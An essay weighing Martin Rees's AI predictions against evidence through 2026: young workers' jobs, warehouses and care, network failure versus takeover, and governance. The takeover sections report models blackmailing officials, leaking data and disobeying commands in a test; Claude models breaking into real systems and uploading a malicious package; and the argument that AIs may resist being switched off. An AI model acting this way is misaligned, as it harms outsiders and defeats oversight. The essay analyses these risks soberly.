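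Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent for those aged 35 to 49. Young people's employment in these occupations fell because firms were hiring fewer of them; they were no more likely than before to leave or lose these jobs.

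Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI. Where people mostly work alongside it, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This fits rather well with Rees's hedged claim that machines would "supplement, if not replace" white-collar workers, since AI seems to supplement experienced workers and replace some of the beginners firms would otherwise have hired.

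The study's most serious difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference falls to about 9 points. When they also allow for interest rates and remote working, it falls to 8, which is small enough to be due to chance. The cause might therefore be a poor job market for graduates in general. However, AI is particularly good at what people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

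Some critics attribute the fall in entry-level hiring to rising interest rates, which made hiring more expensive at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accept that rates affect overall employment but dispute that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Later data support them, because the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations kept widening long after rates peaked, and allowing for interest rates alone barely changes it. Their answer on earlier trends is weaker. The two groups had already diverged during the pandemic, although they had roughly returned to their earlier positions by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll sample, which has too many large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and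 don't claim that AI caused the decline.

Other studies' findings are more consistent on hiring than on total jobs. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Irwin and Brown (2026) cover in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the report's researchers say the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. Goldman Sachs found that job growth had also slowed in AI-exposed industries in other countries, most clearly in Germany and Australia, as Lee Yun-gu (2026) reported for the Korean news site Newsway.

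Punongbayan also cites two contrasting reviews from June 2026. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. These findings are compatible with the Stanford study, which also finds no general loss of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total.

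Employment figures also don't measure changes in the work itself. Rees used to cite translation as an example of what machines could learn. In *We Are Not Machines*, a 2026 book by Sarah O'Connor, professional translators say that their work dried up and that much of what remains is checking a machine's output, which they find stressful and less rewarding. *Inside the great deprofessionalisation*, Dunn's (2026) review of the book, contrasts this with the promise that AI would take over the boring parts of people's jobs.

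On office work, the evidence supports Rees about beginners but not yet about whole professions. Coding was on his list, but programmers alone don't account for the Stanford gap, which remains when computer occupations are left out. It is still unclear whether he is right about surgery, the boldest item on the list.

### Trades, warehouses and care

Amazon's newer warehouses match half of what Rees expected. Dunn describes robots bringing the shelves to the workers, while cameras and AI do the scanning. People still pick up and box each object, because no robot hand does that as well at the right price. The workers no longer have to walk up to ten miles a shift, but O'Connor calls the remaining work "faster, lonelier, and more monotonous".

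The difficulty of building a good robot hand is also why Rees thought plumbers and gardeners were fairly safe. Nothing so far contradicts him. Jobs outside white-collar work have grown, but this is only weak evidence that he was right about plumbers, because the total also includes waiters and nurses. The Stanford rankings don't help much, since they measure exposure to language models and would not reflect a breakthrough in robotics.

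Rees recommended, rather than predicted, that displaced workers become carers, and there is little sign of this happening. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 per cent move into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher.

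O'Connor found that giving care workers more autonomy can produce better results in a sector that people usually think just needs more money and staff. That could raise the status of care work, as Rees wanted, at much less cost than his plan, but it would not create the extra posts.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, has backed a plan like Rees's. Irwin and Brown report that Sperling wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Like Rees, he prefers this to cash payments. Rees values socially useful work for its own sake, while Sperling argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them. Sperling's plan was still a proposal in November 2026, and no government appears to have moved money from AI's gains to carers.

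## Takeover, network failure and the evidence since 2022

Rees's view of the dangers of AI has changed much less since 2022 than AI itself. He still thinks people should worry about the failure of the networks they depend on, and treats an AI takeover as mostly science fiction. Several people who know far more about AI than he does disagree with him about a takeover, and both sides can cite events in 2026 to support their views.

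### What Rees has said since ChatGPT

Rees signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released in May 2023. It says the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

He sounded calmer two months later. On 24 July 2023 he told the House of Lords that talk of "human extinction" might be "scaremongering", according to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament. He still thought the misuse or malfunction of AI could be a threat on the scale of a pandemic. He was less worried about a takeover by superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, than about dependence on networks. He said network failures could disrupt the electricity grid, GPS or the internet and cause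 breakdowns that "cascade globally". But he ended by saying it was still undecided whether to worry more about bugs or about being outsmarted.

The speech and the signature are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can still want governments to work on reducing it. But the statement is about existential risk, whereas Rees himself described a catastrophic danger.

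In his November 2024 video for Digital Science, Rees said it was better to worry about things going wrong than about a superintelligence taking over, as Kundu reports. He was blunter on the podcast Keen On America, probably in 2025, when he told Andrew Keen that he was "very skeptical" of takeover. He feared that a network failure, from an attack or a malfunction, could bring society down within "two or three days". He also repeated his fear of engineered pathogens, and said governments could prevent them only with an impossible degree of surveillance of everyone with the relevant skills.

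Rees may also mind the idea of machine successors less than most people do. The podcast The Trajectory titled its August 2025 interview with him "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

The Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, and Rees spoke in neither debate. He did speak on 4 June, when peers discussed whether Britain needs a general law on AI. He said that warnings of extinction from experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, "may be an exaggeration". Three years of rapid progress in AI had apparently left him neither more nor less worried. According to Hansard's *AI Regulation Bill* (2026), he went on to repeat his concern about networks in nearly the same words as in 2023, but added sabotage to the breakdowns he had mentioned then.

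Rees appears never to have put a probability on an AI catastrophe. He told Keen that the prospect of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was "perhaps higher than it's ever been", but that remark covers catastrophes from every cause, as do the even odds he gave in 2003.

### Failure without an enemy

The best argument for Rees's view is that connected systems can fail badly without anyone intending it. Suppose a hospital has three suppliers of an essential service, and each fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in a billion days. But if all three rent their computers from the same cloud company, and that company fails on one day in a thousand, the hospital loses all three about once in three years. Its managers may not know that the suppliers share this weakness.

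Something like this happened on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half. Recovery took far longer, because technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

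AI could make this kind of failure more likely if many organisations rely on the same few models. In a May 2026 article that DebateUS reproduces, three International Monetary Fund officials warn that dependence on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models increases the damage from any single weakness. They are concerned with banks, where interrupted payments can also destroy confidence and force fire sales of assets.

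Rees's figure of "two or three days" is harder to support. In the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, the Green peer Natalie Bennett described a power cut in Berlin the previous Saturday (Hansard, 2026). It hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes, and although many customers had no electricity until Wednesday, Berlin did not descend into chaos.

This is weaker evidence against Rees than it looks, because the rest of Berlin still had power. People could stay with friends, and generators and engineers could come from elsewhere. A failure across a whole continent would leave nobody outside to help. Bennett also cited a think tank's warning that cutting about 60 undersea cables could reduce data flows by 99 per cent. But no failure close to that scale has happened, so the figure of two or three days remains a guess about how people would behave.

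### Attackers without superintelligence

Rees can also argue that malicious people could do harm with fairly ordinary AI, without a superintelligence. David Anderson, a barrister who had just reviewed Britain's surveillance laws for the government, gave an example in the 2023 debate in which Rees also spoke. Drug researchers use AI to propose new molecules and discard those that a model predicts will be toxic. Researchers showed that reversing the instruction, so that the program selects for toxicity, produces many previously unknown candidates for chemical weapons. Some of the candidates would be false positives, and making the chemical would still be a large obstacle, but the search itself took little more than a computer and an internet connection.

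Hackers face no such obstacle, because they work entirely on computers. In the second of the January 2026 debates, Arlene Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, cited a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in which an Anthropic model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself (Hansard, 2026).

By the autumn much less sophisticated attackers were doing the same. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were new only in being faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it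 had seen.

The agency's report supports Rees on who the attackers are, but its second finding is more reassuring than anything he has said on the subject. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all attacks, the problem is more like burglary than an unstoppable plague. But a careful company can suffer when a careless supplier is hacked, and companies in a more connected economy have more such suppliers.

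### The case for taking takeover seriously

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, was Keen's guest the day before Rees. In *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, Keen reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 10 to 20 per cent, and adds that this is Hinton's way of admitting he has no more idea than anyone else. Hinton shares Rees's worries about cyberattacks that could bring down major banks and about viruses designed with AI, but he also sees a further danger, which Rees doubts.

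The argument for that danger is that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no one able to switch you off. A system that plans well enough may therefore seek those things whatever its goal, and people would be in its way even if it didn't hate them. The House of Lords Library, in its briefing for the debate of 8 January, cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI models harmless business goals inside an imaginary company. Under pressure, some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The experiment shows that a model given a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in real offices, because the researchers designed the situation to provoke it.

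Yetman notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), said in 2026 that there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. This is a personal estimate, and Hubinger considers current models low-risk. It is also far gloomier than anything from Rees, who gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century. Spread evenly, that risk comes to about 7 per cent a decade from all causes together, while Hubinger's higher figure is for AI alone and for human extinction, a worse outcome.

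According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to calculate such odds. Some people who quote them mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. I don't think the difference between Hinton's figure and Hubinger's is informative, but it matters that well-informed people give figures well above zero.

Some forecasts have also shortened since 2015, when Rees could say that cautious experts thought in terms of centuries. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before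 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for such a large claim. The forecast also covers only ability, and a very able system might still do as people ask.

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, is the best-known sceptic. As the engineer Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords in January, LeCun thinks language is only a small part of intelligence, the real world is too messy to learn from text, and superintelligence is a long way off and won't come from language models. Results since then support both sides. Language models have solved open problems in physics but still do poorly at office tasks that need judgement. LeCun's argument is about when superintelligence will arrive and what sort of system it will be, so it gives little reassurance about what happens afterwards.

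Another objection is that machines don't want anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says this was his own main argument in January 2025, but he now counts it among the objections that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. A chess program, for example, can play to win without having desires. Gowers hasn't settled on a probability of extinction and doesn't argue for one, but he points out that lowering it by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives on average. Even someone who thinks takeover very unlikely therefore has reason to want more work on preventing it.

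Other mathematicians have gone further. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, a post Rees once held, to express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that they wanted the society to declare an emergency, and that almost 200 researchers had signed the letter by the next day.

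Rees has not answered these arguments in detail. He calls takeover science fiction, but the fact that most people first met the idea there is not a reason to think it false. Engineered pandemics also sounded like science fiction to many readers when he described them in 2003. His doubt about takeover may still be right, but his case for worrying about network failure doesn't support it, since both dangers could be real.

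### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

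In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly and not merely been misled. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

The incidents resemble what Rees has been warning about. No one meant any harm, the original mistake was a mundane settings error, and the damage reached strangers because the computers were connected. None of the models tried to seize power. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Dead'* (2026), published less than two weeks after the last disclosure, still found no evidence that today's AI can take control on its own.

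They also support part of the argument that AI could take over. The testers wrongly believed they had confined the models. The models then kept working towards their goals despite signs that real people would suffer. A more capable system that did the same with a more ambitious goal would be much harder to stop, even if it did not seek power for its own sake.

Rees's contrast between takeover and dependence also leaves out a possibility between the two. The House of Lords Library, drawing on a 2025 international scientific report, distinguishes active from passive loss of control of AI. In active loss, AI systems undermine human control. In passive loss, people stop supervising the systems properly because the decisions are too fast or complicated to follow, or because a company that checks everything would lose business to one that doesn't. The dependence Rees fears could gradually lead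 a country into passive loss of control, leaving nobody able to run the grid without AI.

An AI that tried to take over would probably use the weaknesses Rees worries about. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that advanced AI could attack critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Jacob Coxon?* (2026). Protecting power grids better and monitoring laboratories more closely would therefore be useful whichever side is right.

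### The international bodies Rees wanted

Rees has kept asking for stronger international institutions. In an interview after the book came out, The Cambridge Student's *In Conversation with Lord Martin Rees*, he repeated the book's call for new global bodies and wanted one of them to control the "massive conglomerates" of the internet. He told the Lords in 2023 that companies should test new algorithms as thoroughly as drugs are tested before wide use, under rules with "global range".

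By December 2026 many international bodies dealt with AI, but none had powers like those of the nuclear agency's inspectors. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Council of Europe has drawn up the first international agreement on AI, which deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain coordinates a network of governments that develops methods for testing advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of these models, but only because the companies agreed.

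The United States has also relied on voluntary commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Outside audits are a step towards the testing Rees asked for, but he wanted an enforceable system, and these commitments cover only American companies, which can withdraw from them.

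Some British politicians want much more. The former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues for an international ban on superintelligence, saying that no government gains from a technology nobody can control. Tarassenko thinks even a moratorium would be unenforceable. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, suggested in January that governments could monitor the supply of advanced chips and the data centres that use them. The chip supply depends on a few manufacturers of specialised machines.

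If Goldsmith is right, the nuclear model suits AI takeover, which Rees doubts, better than the cyberattacks and network failures he fears. Training a superintelligence would probably require data centres too large to hide, but a hacker can use a cheap open AI model without one, and a faulty software update can cause a network failure without any attack. Governments can do a good deal about cyberattacks and network failures without a treaty, for instance by requiring hospitals and payment systems to be able to work offline for several days.
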